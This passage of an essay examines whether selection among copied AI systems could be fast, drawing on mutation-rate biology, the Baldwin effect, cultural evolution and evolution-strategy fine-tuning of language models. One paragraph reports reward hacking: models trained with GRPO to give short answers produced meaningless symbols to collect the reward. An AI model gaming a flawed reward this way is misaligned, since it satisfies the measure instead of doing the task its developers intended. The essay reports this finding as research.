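| Animals, including mammals | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 3 to 30 (for three billion bases) |
| RNA viruses | 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 to 1 (for 10,000 bases) |

Ellen is right about RNA viruses but wrong about ordinary bacteria, which make 5 to 50 times fewer errors per base in each generation than animals do. The human rate per cell division is somewhat lower than the bacterial one, because a human generation includes about two hundred divisions on average. But children inherit the errors of the whole generation, so the rate per generation is the one that affects their fitness.

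The pattern in the table counts against the idea that complex organisms have moved away from random mutation towards better methods. Michael Lynch's drift-barrier hypothesis offers another explanation for the difference between bacteria and animals. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so selection always favours a lower mutation rate. It can lower the rate only until the benefit of lowering it further is too small to overcome genetic drift.

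A mutator is a gene variant that makes copying less accurate. Suppose one adds one harmful mutation per hundred offspring, and each such mutation lowers fitness by 1%. In a species with sex, recombination soon separates the mutator from the mutations it causes. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* cites Lynch's estimate that the mutator's disadvantage is therefore about equal to the damage from a single generation, which here is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Selection has little effect on disadvantages much smaller than 1/*N*<sub>e</sub>, where *N*<sub>e</sub> is the effective population size (the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift). The mutator can therefore spread by chance if *N*<sub>e</sub> is 1,000, but selection reliably removes it if *N*<sub>e</sub> is a million.

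The drift-barrier hypothesis predicts that species with larger populations have lower mutation rates, and across the tree of life they generally do. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* reports that rates vary by three orders of magnitude and calls the drift barrier the best explanation so far. Sung, Ackerman and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life*, found the same relation in 14 species for errors that add or remove DNA letters. RNA viruses are an exception. They have huge populations but high error rates, perhaps because more accurate copying would slow them down.

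The hypothesis also faces a serious challenge. The study that lists the rate for *E. coli* calculated where the barrier should lie in several species and found that actual rates were far higher, by a factor of about 2,000 for *E. coli*, more than 3,000 for baker's yeast and over 100 for fruit flies. If these estimates are right, drift is not what stops rates from falling. Instead, greater accuracy may take too much time or energy, or have harmful side effects. In *Antimutator and Mutational Spectrum Effects Can Combine to Reduce Evolutionary Potential*, for example, a strain of *E. coli* with an unusually low mutation rate reached a smaller population size under crowded conditions. De Manuel and colleagues leave open whether drift or such drawbacks set the rates in animals.

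On either explanation, low mutation rates support one part of Ellen's argument, that random changes to working code do harm on average. They don't show that random change is a poor way to search. A population can improve even if only one mutation in ten thousand helps, because selection removes the rest. In a sexual species, recombination soon separates the mutator from any useful mutation it has caused, so the mutator spreads little when that mutation does. In that case, selection keeps mutation rates low whether or not higher rates would speed up adaptation.

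Without sex, a mutator gene stays in the same genome as the beneficial mutations it causes, so higher mutation rates sometimes spread. Half of the populations in Lenski's long-term experiment with *E. coli* became mutators, according to *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts*. One of them later reduced its mutation rate, but not to the original level. The experiment's website, The LTEE, suggests why. If a strain mutates a hundred times faster than its ancestor, halving the rate removes half of the harm but still leaves it with fifty times as many beneficial mutations as the ancestor had. So, to answer Ellen's question, genomes do sometimes evolve to allow more errors, when there is still much to improve and nothing separates the mutator gene from the beneficial mutations it causes.

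### Old environments and new ones

In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) compared evolved bias with a higher mutation rate in the same system. They used Avida, a virtual world in which small programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for space. Each of two environments rewarded a set of logical tasks and penalised tasks that the other rewarded. After about 30,000 generations, the researchers took the most common program from each population and made every possible version of it with one or two changes, more than three million per program. They counted how many were perfectly adapted to the other environment.

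In populations that had always lived in the first environment, the median was one. Where the environments had alternated about every 30 generations, it was nearly 46,000, or about 1.5% of all the versions. The mutations were as blind as before, but the programs had evolved to a place on the landscape where mutations led to the other solution much more often. Where the environment had switched at random among 64 sets of rewards, leaving no pattern to learn, the median was only 16, which did not differ significantly from the result for a constant environment.

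This bias helped populations adapt quickly when a familiar environment returned. In entirely new environments, a higher mutation rate helped instead, and it evolved alongside the bias when the experimenters allowed the rate to change. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, had found a middle case in simulated logic circuits and RNA molecules. Populations that evolved under changing goals adapted rapidly to new goals if these combined the same subgoals in new ways. Even familiar conditions don't guarantee such results, since *The variability of evolvability* found that whether evolvability increased depended heavily on the fitness landscape.

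Biology therefore offers a limited precedent for Ellen's fourth premise. Evolved systems can bias their own variation towards useful changes without foresight, but the bias reflects what worked before. Machines could draw on a much larger record, as when a language model trained on millions of programs proposes a change to one. Whether their variants would also be good at getting copied depends on how closely the conditions that decide copying resemble those in which the machines learned.

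## Does learning speed selection up or slow it down?

An animal's offspring don't inherit what it has learned, but learning can still affect which genes spread. Suppose a new kind of nut reaches an island, and the birds there have to learn to open it. Birds born with some of the right movements learn sooner, eat better and leave more offspring. If the nut stays important, the whole species may eventually be born able to open it. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, one of three people who proposed it independently in 1896. The effect resembles Lamarckism, the discredited theory that parents pass on acquired traits, but the philosopher Papineau explains that Baldwin and the others were looking for a Darwinian mechanism with a similar result.

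The Baldwin effect is the closest biological test of Ellen's claim that selection would be more powerful among machines that learn. The evidence is mixed, because learning can either speed selection up or slow it down.

### Twenty genes and a thousand guesses

In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) simulated organisms that each had a neural network with 20 possible connections, each controlled by one gene. Only one of the 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million) arrangements was useful, so the fitness landscape was flat except for a single spike, and a network with 19 correct connections was no better than one with none.

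Each gene came in three versions. One made the connection, one left it out, and the third left the decision to a switch that the organism set by learning. In the first generation of 1,000 organisms, about half the genes were learnable, a quarter were right and a quarter were wrong. Each organism had up to 1,000 trials. In every trial it set its switches at random, and it stopped if it found the working network. An organism with even one wrong gene could never succeed. Fitness was

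1 + 19*n*/1000

where *n* is the number of trials left when the organism succeeded. It was therefore 1 for an organism that failed and 20 for one born with the complete network. Fitter organisms were more likely to become parents, and each child combined parts of two parents' genomes. Children inherited the learnable genes but not the switch settings that their parents had found.

The table gives the average fitness, calculated from this rule, of an organism without any wrong genes.

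| Learnable genes (all others right) | Average fitness |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.01 |
| 15 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 |
| 0 | 20 |

Without learning, every organism except the perfect one would have a fitness of 1. With learning, fitness rises gradually as organisms get closer to perfect, because one that is partly right has some chance of finding the rest. Houghton says this gives value to a subset of the required genes that would otherwise be useless.

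About three of the first 1,000 organisms would have had no wrong genes, which was enough for selection to start from. Well within 50 generations, selection had almost eliminated the wrong genes and most organisms could learn the solution quickly. Many learnable genes remained, however. The table shows that an organism with five of them already has 97% of the maximum fitness, so selection hardly favours replacing them. When Hinton and Nowlan ran the simulation without learning, it never found the solution.

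Fifty generations of 1,000 organisms make 50,000 organisms, far fewer than the million possible networks. But those organisms can run up to 50 million trials between them. Hinton and Nowlan count this as a large saving because a trial takes much less time and energy than producing a new animal. The saving may be small for software, where trying a new setting can take about as much computing as trying a new copy.

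Random guessing is also a very simple kind of learning, and Hinton and Nowlan expected better methods to strengthen the effect on problems that provide some guidance during the search. *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley, 1992) reports a simulation in which learning and evolution together were more successful than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end.

### Could selection have done it alone?

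Hinton and Nowlan argued that evolution failed without learning because of mating. A perfect organism would almost always mate with an imperfect one, and their children would usually lose the perfect combination of genes. Hinton and Nowlan claimed that a perfect organism would have fewer than one perfect child on average.

*Phenotypic plasticity, the Baldwin effect, and the speeding up of evolution* (Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari, 2015) shows that this is wrong. Each child takes the first part of its genome from one parent and the rest from the other, with the division at a random point. If a perfect organism supplies the first part and a random one supplies the rest, the child is perfect about once in 19 times. A perfect organism has a fitness of 20, so it gets about 20 such matings for each one that an ordinary organism gets. Those 20 matings produce about 1.05 perfect children on average,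 and the matings in which it supplies the second part add more. The perfect genotype's numbers therefore tend to grow exponentially once it appears.

In simulations of 1,000 organisms that could not learn, the perfect genotype took over in 14 of 100 runs within 150 generations. In the other runs, drift often removed the right version of some gene before the full combination arose, and there was no mutation to bring it back. With about 10,000 organisms, the perfect genotype almost always took over. With 100,000, this took an average of 28 generations, about as long as it took Hinton and Nowlan's learners.

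Santos and colleagues also point out that the result depended heavily on the chosen numbers. An average organism in the first generation had ten learnable genes, which allow 1,024 combinations, and it had 1,000 trials. With 30 genes and the same number of trials, even an arbitrarily large population of learners would need more than 1,000 generations.

Learning let a small population search about as well as one a hundred times larger, but it was not essential. Hinton and Nowlan thought the Baldwin effect mattered only where the landscape would be hard to search without learning. *Undermining the Baldwin expediting effect* (Ancel, 2000) notes that the models in which the effect speeds up evolution assume one very fit phenotype and treat all others as equally fit. Measured landscapes usually have many more uphill paths. Santos and colleagues say there is no clear evidence of the Baldwin effect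 in nature.

### When learning hides good genes

The biologist Daniel Papaj reached the opposite conclusion with a model of insects that had to adapt to a single host plant. Each insect is born with a response to the plant between 0 and 1, where 1 is ideal. Learning moves the response towards 1 over the insect's life. Fitness is 1 minus the square of the insect's average distance from the ideal.

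Without learning, two insects with *x* = 0.2 and *x* = 0.6 have fitnesses of 0.36 and 0.84, so the better one leaves more than twice as many offspring. At one of the learning rates Papaj considered, 100 learning trials shrink the average distance from the ideal to about a sixth of what it was at birth. The fitnesses become 0.982 and 0.996, and the better genotype's advantage falls from 133% to 1.4%. By the usual formula, the better genotype would need about 1,700 generations to take over a population of 100,000, instead of 27.

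Giles Mayley, a researcher in artificial life, later called this the hiding effect. Selection acts on what animals do, so if they all end up doing nearly the same thing, differences in their genes hardly affect which of them have offspring. Learning can expose some of these differences again if it takes time or leads to dangerous mistakes, because an insect that needs less of it still has an advantage. *No Pain, No Gain* (Mayley, 1996) discusses this subject.

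Learning can both speed up and slow down selection on the same trait. Morgan and colleagues (2020) report evidence that learning makes a useful behaviour appear sooner. According to the theory they cite, learning then slows the spread of genes that would make the behaviour innate, because those genes add little once animals learn the behaviour reliably. The same slowing occurred in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, where many genes remained learnable.

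### The condition for each outcome

Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff (2009), in *The Influence of Learning on Evolution*, found a simple rule that covers both cases. Let *f*(*x*) be the fitness of genotype *x* without learning and *f*<sub>L</sub>(*x*) its fitness with learning. They define the gain function as

*g*(*x*) = *f*<sub>L</sub>(*x*)/*f*(*x*)

Learning multiplies fitness by a factor *g*. If *g* rises as genotypes get better, learning speeds evolution up. If *g* falls, learning slows it down, and if *g* is constant, learning makes no difference.

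Suppose that, without learning, a better genotype has a 3% advantage over a poorer one. The table shows four ways learning could change that advantage, and the time to fixation for each in a population of 100,000.

| | Poorer genotype | Better genotype | Advantage | Generations to fixation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 1.00 | 1.03 | 3% | 779 |
| Learning adds 10% to the poorer, 20% to the better | 1.10 | 1.236 | 12.4% | 198 |
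| Learning adds 20% to the poorer, 17% to the better | 1.20 | 1.205 | 0.4% | 5,400 |
| Learning adds 20% to both | 1.20 | 1.236 | 3% | 779 |
| Learning adds 1.00 to the poorer, 1.02 to the better | 2.00 | 2.05 | 2.5% | 930 |

In the last row, selection becomes slower even though the better genotype gains more from learning and the fitness gap grows from 0.03 to 0.05. The speed of selection depends on the ratio of the two fitnesses, and 0.05 is a smaller share of 2.00 (2.5%) than 0.03 is of 1.00 (3%).

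The effect of learning also depends on the shape of the fitness landscape. Paenke and colleagues show that if learning moves every individual's trait the same distance in the right direction, it speeds evolution up where the logarithm of fitness curves upwards and slows it down where the logarithm curves downwards. *The Baldwin effect under multi-peaked fitness landscapes* (2012) mentions a model in which random variation around the inherited trait slowed evolution on a bell-shaped peak but sped it up on one with a flatter top and steeper sides.

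The rule assumes that fitness rises steadily across the range of genotypes in the population, and it gives only the average change over a single generation. It can't predict how long a population will take to cross a fitness valley, which depends on rare events. Paenke and colleagues cite a model by Elhanan Borenstein and others in which several forms of learning make valleys shallower, so that populations reach the highest peak sooner on average.

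### An experiment with fruit flies

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki tested the effect of learning in living fruit flies. They let the flies lay eggs on pineapple or orange, but bred the next generation only from eggs laid on one of the two. In half of the experiment, they first gave the flies a chance to learn by adding a bitter chemical to the other fruit. They then replaced the bitter fruit before collecting the eggs. After 23 generations, they measured which fruit the flies preferred without any training.

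| Fruit that selection favoured | Preference at the start | After 23 generations, no learning | After 23 generations, with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pineapple | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Orange | 58% | 72% | 66% |

Learning sped up evolution when selection favored a preference for pineapple and slowed it down when selection favored a preference for orange. Paenke and colleagues suggest that flies with an intermediate preference gain most from learning, because a fly that strongly prefers the wrong fruit rarely tries the other one, and a fly that already prefers the right fruit has little left to learn. Selection for pineapple started with flies whose preference for it was below that intermediate level, so flies with better genotypes gained more from learning. Selection for orange started with flies whose preference for it was already above that level, so flies with better genotypes gained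 less.

A simulation with a gain function of this shape gave the same pattern, but this is weak support because Paenke and colleagues chose the function with these results in mind and tuned it to be steepest near the starting preferences. They also accept that other explanations are possible. Still, the experiment shows that the same species with the same kind of training can evolve faster or slower, depending on where it starts.

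### What a machine's copies inherit

The Baldwin effect and the hiding effect both depend on animals passing on their genes but not what they have learned. Hinton and Nowlan explain that learning would be hard to pass on through genes because an animal would have to work out which genetic changes would produce the behaviour it had learned. That would mean running the complicated process of development and learning in reverse.

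Copies of a trained neural network avoid this problem because they inherit its weights. If one copy has learned something that gets it copied more often, all its descendants start with that knowledge. Paenke and colleagues mention that engineers have used this kind of inheritance successfully in artificial evolution. But they cite work showing that such inheritance is a disadvantage in quickly changing environments, where what a parent learned may be out of date.

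The hiding effect still applies to anything that shapes learning but is not changed by it, such as a network's architecture or the program that trains it. Suppose one company's training program is much better than another's. If both companies train until their systems do equally well, users have no reason to prefer either system, and the better program spreads no faster. If training is expensive, the better program does have an advantage, just as differences between insects are exposed when learning takes them a lot of time or energy.

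Ellen's fourth premise is therefore stronger for copied weights than we would expect from biology alone. But the gain function still matters for systems that keep learning after people copy them. If weaker systems catch up quickly in use, selection has smaller differences to act on.

### Selection inside the immune system

When a virus infects the body, some white blood cells called B cells happen to carry antibodies that bind to it weakly. These cells multiply in the lymph nodes and in a few weeks produce antibodies that often bind ten to a hundred times more tightly, and sometimes much more. This process, called affinity maturation, works by mutation and selection among cells within one body.

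An enzyme in the dividing B cells mutates the parts of the antibody genes that determine what the antibody binds to. It causes about one mutation per thousand bases per division, roughly a million times the normal rate. These parts total about 700 bases, so a cell gets a new mutation there in most divisions. At the normal rate, a new mutation there would take more than a million divisions. If the enzyme mutated the whole genome at this rate, each division would cause around six million errors and the cell would die.

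Cells with better antibodies capture more of the virus and display pieces of it to other immune cells, which signal them to keep dividing. Most of the rest die. If a better cell leaves twice as many descendants as its rivals in each round, its line grows from one cell in a thousand to half the population in ten rounds, or roughly ten days.

The mutations are blind, and many make the antibody worse. Affinity maturation is fast because the mutations concentrate where they might help, the test takes only hours, and the result strongly affects how much a cell multiplies. Selection among machines could be fast for the same reasons, even if their variants were random.

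Selection can also get out of control in this process, even though the system evolved to control it. The enzyme sometimes damages other genes, and a B cell may then multiply without any signal from other cells. Many lymphomas, cancers of the immune system, begin this way. The body's many safeguards usually stop such cells, so lymphomas are rare compared with the enormous number of B cells that go through this process. The speed of selection matters less here than whether the safeguards can still stop these cells.

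### How fast does culture change?

Human culture has two of the features that Ellen expects of machines. People improve a technique on purpose before passing it on, and they can learn it from anyone, not only from their parents. If these features made selection thousands of times faster, the speedup should be visible in the history of technology.

*The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) compared 573 rates of change in human technologies with 503 rates in animal bodies. The technological measurements included arrowhead length, pot thickness and house depth. Both kinds of rate look higher over short periods, because changes often reverse and cancel out over longer ones, so Perreault compared rates over periods of the same length. Over one year, technologies typically changed by about 2.2% and animals by about 1.5%. Over a thousand years, the figures were 42% and 6%.

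By these rates, culture thus changed about six times faster over a thousand years. It also changed faster per generation at every time scale, taking a human generation as 20 years. But some traditions hardly changed. Japanese smiths made swords by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years. Perreault suggests that conformity and punishing people who break with custom can hold change back.

In a later study, Armand Leroi and others questioned whether modern culture evolves faster than animals do. They found that pop songs, novels, medical articles and cars changed about as fast as many animal populations, as Scientific American reported in 2020. However, biologists had studied those animals because they hoped to see evolution happen within decades, so the animals' rates of change may be close to the upper limit for animals. Perreault told Inside Science that the animals also had generations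 of only about a year. If culture and these animals change equally fast per year, culture changes about twenty times as much in a human generation as the animals do in one of theirs. The study did not include computers, which Leroi expected to evolve much faster.

Neither study separates selection from deliberate design, fashion or chance, so both measure the speed of change, not the strength of selection. They suggest that purposeful improvement and horizontal transfer are not enough to make change thousands of times faster. For most of history, people had to learn each technique by practice, and they often preferred what they already knew. A computer can copy a skill without practising it, but the preference for the familiar remains an obstacle because people and companies still decide which programs to replace.

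### Learning and its reward signals

Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, argues that learning became valuable because genomes can hold only a limited amount of information. Suppose one genotype leaves 1 + *s* times as many offspring as all the others, its genome has *L* sites, and each site has a probability *p* of a copying error. The genotype persists only if enough of its offspring are perfect copies, which requires

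(1 + *s*)(1 − *p*)<sup>*L*</sup> > 1

The longest genome that selection can maintain is then about ln(1 + *s*)/*p* sites, which Krakauer rounds to 1/*p*. This is probably not the main limit for most species. *E. coli* makes about one error per thousand genome copies, so its genome could be hundreds of times longer, and Watkins's calculation gives a much higher limit for species that reproduce sexually.

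Krakauer's argument is stronger. He points out that learning gains information by removing false beliefs and unsuccessful habits instead of organisms. For selection to pick out one of a million asexual genotypes, which provides about 20 bits, all the others have to disappear. A person also gains about 20 bits by memorising a six-digit number, without any deaths.

The two processes have the same mathematical form. If *x<sub>i</sub>* is the share of genotype *i* in a population, *f<sub>i</sub>* its fitness and *f̄* the average fitness, then

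rate of change of *x<sub>i</sub>* = *x<sub>i</sub>*(*f<sub>i</sub>* − *f̄*)

In a simple model of learning by reward, *x<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of a behaviour and *f<sub>i</sub>* is its reward, so behaviours with above-average rewards become more common. Krakauer concludes that learning is limited too, in that what an animal learns cannot be more complex than the reward signal. If a dog gets a biscuit however it sits, the biscuits can't teach it which way of sitting its owner prefers. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, the organisms could already recognise the one working network among a million at the start, so neither learning nor selection had to produce that ability.

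The limit holds only if the reward signal includes everything the reward depends on, so a learner in a rich environment can still learn a great deal. A chess program may receive only one signal per game, for a win or a loss, and still learn very complicated play, because the rules of chess and the opponent's moves determine which games it wins.

Krakauer also suggests that organisms may raise the limit by changing their surroundings. A bird's nest creates conditions that may favour new traits, which may lead to a different kind of nest, and so on. He calls this speculative. Programs might do something similar if they wrote the texts or tests used to train later programs, although such material could repeat old errors without adding anything new.

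For machines, the content of the training signal probably matters more than its size. A program trained only on mathematical problems gets no information about why customers choose one program over another. If those choices determine which programs people copy, selection has to supply the information, one round of copying at a time. But if developers train a system on user ratings or sales, the signal includes information about what gets copied, and the system can learn in one training run what selection might have taken many rounds to find.

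## How does evolutionary search compare with gradient descent on computers?

Gradient descent uses a slope for every parameter, while selection uses only a score for each complete variant. Even a network with three parameters shows how much difference this makes.

Suppose the network multiplies three inputs by three weights and adds the results. The inputs are 1, 2 and 3 and every weight is 1, so the output is 6. The correct output is 8, and the error is the square of the gap, which is 4. The slope of the error for each weight is

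2 × (output − target) × input

which gives −4, −8 and −12. All three slopes share the factor 2 × (6 − 8), so once the program has computed it, each weight takes only one more multiplication. If each weight moves by a hundredth of its slope in the direction that reduces the error, the weights become 1.04, 1.08 and 1.12. The output rises to 6.56 and the error falls to 2.07.

In networks with many layers, an algorithm called backpropagation computes such shared factors from the output back to the input and reuses them for every parameter. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) estimate in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* that leaving out backpropagation saves about two thirds of the computation. Computing a full set of slopes therefore takes about three times as much computation as running the network once, regardless of how many parameters it has.

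An evolution strategy tries random changes to the parameters and moves towards those that scored well. In the example, one trial might change the three weights by +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1, giving an error of 3.24, and another by −0.1, +0.1 and +0.1, giving an error of 2.56. The second trial did better than average and the first did worse, so the strategy adds some of the second change and subtracts the same amount of the first. This lowers the first weight, raises the second and leaves the third alone, although all three should rise, the third most. A step of the same length as the gradient step reduces the error only to 3.59.

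More trials average out these mistakes, but each trial changes every parameter at once and returns a single score. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, show that in the simplest case the useless part of the step is longer than the useful part by a factor of about

√(*d*/*N*)

where *d* is the number of parameters and *N* the number of trials. To make the two parts equally long, the strategy needs about as many trials as there are parameters. A model with seven billion parameters would need seven billion trials for each step, while gradient descent would need the equivalent of three.

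Gradient descent is also a local method, so locality doesn't explain this gap. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, prove for a broad class of problems that the average step of an evolution strategy converges to the gradient as the random changes get smaller. With enough small trials, the two methods take the same step but use very different amounts of computation. With larger changes, an evolution strategy is slightly less local than gradient descent, because it maximises the average score of the variants around the current parameters, as *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) explains.

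### Learning from a score alone

Often the slope cannot be computed. In a video game, for example, the score depends on how the game responds to thousands of button presses, and backpropagation cannot run through the game. Reinforcement learning tries out actions and makes those that led to high scores more likely. It uses backpropagation to work out how each parameter affects the choice of actions, but it still has to find good actions by trial and error. An evolution strategy is therefore much more competitive with reinforcement learning than with gradient descent on a known error.

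Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used 51 Atari games to compare an evolution strategy with a standard reinforcement learning method based on gradient descent. With about the same amount of computation, the evolution strategy beat the other method's published results on 23 games and did worse on 28. On most games it needed three to ten times as much data to match the other method, but it used less computation each time it played a game.

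Evolutionary search was also easy to spread over many computers. If all the computers generate the same random changes from a shared list of seeds, they only have to send each other the scores. Teaching a simulated human figure to walk took 11 hours on one machine with 18 processor cores and 10 minutes on 80 such machines.

Long tasks also favour evolution strategies. Reinforcement learning varies every action at random, so the noise in its estimates grows with the number of actions. An evolution strategy varies the parameters once and then plays a whole game with them. Salimans and colleagues also argued that the number of parameters exaggerates how hard a problem is. Feeding a simple model every input twice doubles its parameters but makes the problem no harder, and an evolution strategy with suitably smaller changes behaves exactly as before.

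### Fine-tuning language models

Their networks were small by today's standards, and few researchers expected the method to work on models a thousand times larger. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) then used it to fine-tune language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, training finished models further on a particular task. Each step used only 30 trials.

The main task was Countdown, in which the model has to combine a few given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues compared their method with reinforcement learning methods, including the widely used GRPO. GRPO has the model answer each question several times and uses backpropagation to make the better answers more likely.

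With the same number of trial answers, the evolution strategy raised accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points across seven models, while GRPO raised it by 21. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 0.1% to 14.4% with the evolution strategy, but reached at most 0.5% with reinforcement learning.

Two other groups repeated the comparison. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on four mathematical tasks, and GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) tested a newer model on four tasks, and the evolution strategy did better on all four after 300 steps. The table shows the results on Countdown and one from Sarkar and colleagues, who used a faster version of the evolution strategy.

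| Study | Model | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Abdi and colleagues | the same | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Abdi and colleagues | the same | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen 3, 4 billion | 78.6% | 74.5% |
| Sarkar and colleagues | RWKV-7, 1.5 billion | 35% | 23% |

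For the Llama model, the two groups got nearly the same result with the evolution strategy but very different results with GRPO. This suggests that much of the evolution strategy's lead in the 2025 paper came from a weak GRPO baseline, although Qiu and colleagues had searched for good settings for each model. Abdi and colleagues say that the evolution strategy came within three to four points of GRPO, but it was 22 points behind with the Llama model on this task.

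Neither method is reliably better. But 30 trials were enough for evolutionary search over billions of parameters to compete with a standard method that uses backpropagation, though the simple calculation suggested that 30 would be far too few.

### What the random steps leave behind

Abdi and colleagues also found that their evolution strategy damaged abilities the model already had. As the model was trained on Countdown, its score on a test of everyday reasoning fell by about 10% from its best level, and it kept falling after Countdown performance had stopped improving. With GRPO, the score stayed stable.

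The likely cause is that the evolution strategy moves the parameters much further than it needs to. Hoy and colleagues trained one model on four tasks in turn, with 100 steps for each. If nearly all of the movement is random, the distance from the starting point should be about

√(*α*<sup>2</sup>*dT*/*N*)

where *α* is the step size and *T* the number of steps. With their values (*α* = 0.00075, four billion parameters and 30 trials), this gives 87 after the first task and 173 after all four. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0. GRPO moved the model by only 1.0 and 1.8.

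So the model improved while its parameters drifted almost at random, much as a population can drift along a neutral network of genotypes. The drift did some harm, since accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8% after the four tasks, while with GRPO it rose slightly. But on an instruction-following test, the model gained two points with the evolution strategy and lost one with GRPO.

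Hoy and colleagues blended the weights of the two trained models in various proportions, and the mixtures performed about as well as the originals. The two methods had moved the weights in nearly unrelated directions, yet there was no valley of poor performance between their solutions.

Searching for a good neighbourhood instead of a single good point may also make it harder to exploit a flawed reward. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for short answers without checking whether they were correct. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless a penalty kept them close to their original behaviour. Models trained with the evolution strategy never did so, even without the penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a trick that earns one model a high reward rarely works for all the slightly altered versions of that model, so it does not raise their average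 reward much.

### Why thirty trials can be enough

Qiu and colleagues did not know why so few trials were enough. They suggested that fine-tuning a language model may have low intrinsic dimension, meaning that relatively few combinations of parameters matter. The doubled inputs in 2017 illustrated the same idea. Low intrinsic dimension would also explain why a model can tolerate so much random movement of its parameters.

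Dailey and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, worked out how this tolerance makes small populations possible. In their model of the landscape, the expected gain from one step is roughly

*A* − *B*/*N*

Here *A* is the gain from the useful part of the step, which doesn't depend on the number of trials, and *B*/*N* is the harm from the useless part. Suppose *B* is three times *A*. With two trials, the average step makes the model worse. With 30 it achieves 90% of the possible gain, and another 270 trials raise that only to 99%. When Dailey and colleagues varied the number of trials for a model with seven billion parameters, the gain levelled off at about 30. With 30 trials, the useless part of each step is about 15,000 times as long as the useful part.

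This result applies to steps of a fixed size. In the same formula, *A* is proportional to the step size and *B* to its square, so ten times as many trials allow steps ten times as long. Thirty trials are enough for short steps, which may be all that fine-tuning needs, but a model that had to change much more would need more trials or more steps.

In the experiments, some of the 30 variants scored higher than the parent model early in training. Later, all 30 scored lower in almost every round, yet the parent kept improving. In a space with billions of dimensions, these random changes have nearly the same length, so they all do similar general damage. The differences between their scores still show which directions are better. If the parent scores 70 and the variants score between 50 and 60, the changes that scored 60 probably point partly in a useful direction, and a short step that way can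 raise the parent's score to 71.

Smaller changes produced more variants that beat the parent, but training was slower. A tiny change to a language model makes it gain or lose a few correct answers mostly by chance, and this noise hid the useful differences. Larger changes made the differences easier to measure.

An evolution strategy uses its variants' scores to construct a new model and keeps none of the variants, so it can make progress even when every variant is worse than the parent. Natural selection could not, because a parent whose mutants are all worse is on a local peak.

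Averaging also helps in the same way as recombination. For a step of the same total length, the useful part is about 2.7 times shorter when following the best of 30 random changes than when following a weighted average of all 30. On a simple slope without noise, doing as well as the average of 30 would require picking the best of about 30 million changes. In a test by Dailey and colleagues, following the best change worked, but clearly less well than averaging. The results with 30 trials are therefore evidence about a method that combines variants, but little evidence about selection that only copies the best one.

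The minimum may be even lower than 30. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, got improvements with two trials per step on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The usual method rescales the scores in each round to a standard spread. With two trials, this gives a lead of one correct answer as much weight as a lead of fifty, so chance differences cause full-sized steps. Cho and Han left out the rescaling. They don't claim that two trials are always enough. If both trials produce the same number of correct answers, the round provides no information.

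### Starting from nothing

All of these experiments began with models that gradient descent had already trained on vast amounts of text. Sarkar and colleagues also tried pretraining, in which a network starts with random parameters and learns to predict text.

They first had to reduce the computation that large populations need. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has nearly 17 million weights, and generating a separate random change to each weight for every variant would take a lot of computation. Their method, EGGROLL, produces a change to the whole layer by multiplying two lists of 4,096 random numbers. This made training about a hundred times faster for models with billions of parameters. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that the shortcut adds only 0.098% to the sampling noise for layers of this width. Their own version halves the number of evaluations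 per random change. With equal training time, it did better than EGGROLL in eleven of fourteen tests and significantly worse in none.

Sarkar and colleagues used evolutionary search, with up to 1,048,576 variants per step, to train a small network to predict text. It predicted slightly better than a network of similar size trained by gradient descent on the same amount of data (3.40 bits per character against 3.58, where lower is better), but training took about 180 times as much computing time. The two networks also had different designs, and the second was trained with a plain form of gradient descent that developers of language models rarely use now. Evolutionary search did much worse with two variants per step than with large numbers of them.

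The gap between the methods is therefore small in fine-tuning and large in pretraining, where a model gains most of its knowledge. Gradient descent is still the better choice for training a large model from scratch.

### Selection among models that are learning

*Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023) points out that gradient descent is more like learning within a lifetime than like natural selection. Engineers can therefore combine the two in one system, using selection to determine how a model learns and gradient descent to train it.

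*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a system. Several copies of a language model train side by side on a collection of puzzles. Mutations change their training settings, and occasionally a duplicate of a stronger copy, including everything it has learned, replaces a weaker one. Selection therefore acts on the products of learning, as in Ellen's fourth premise.

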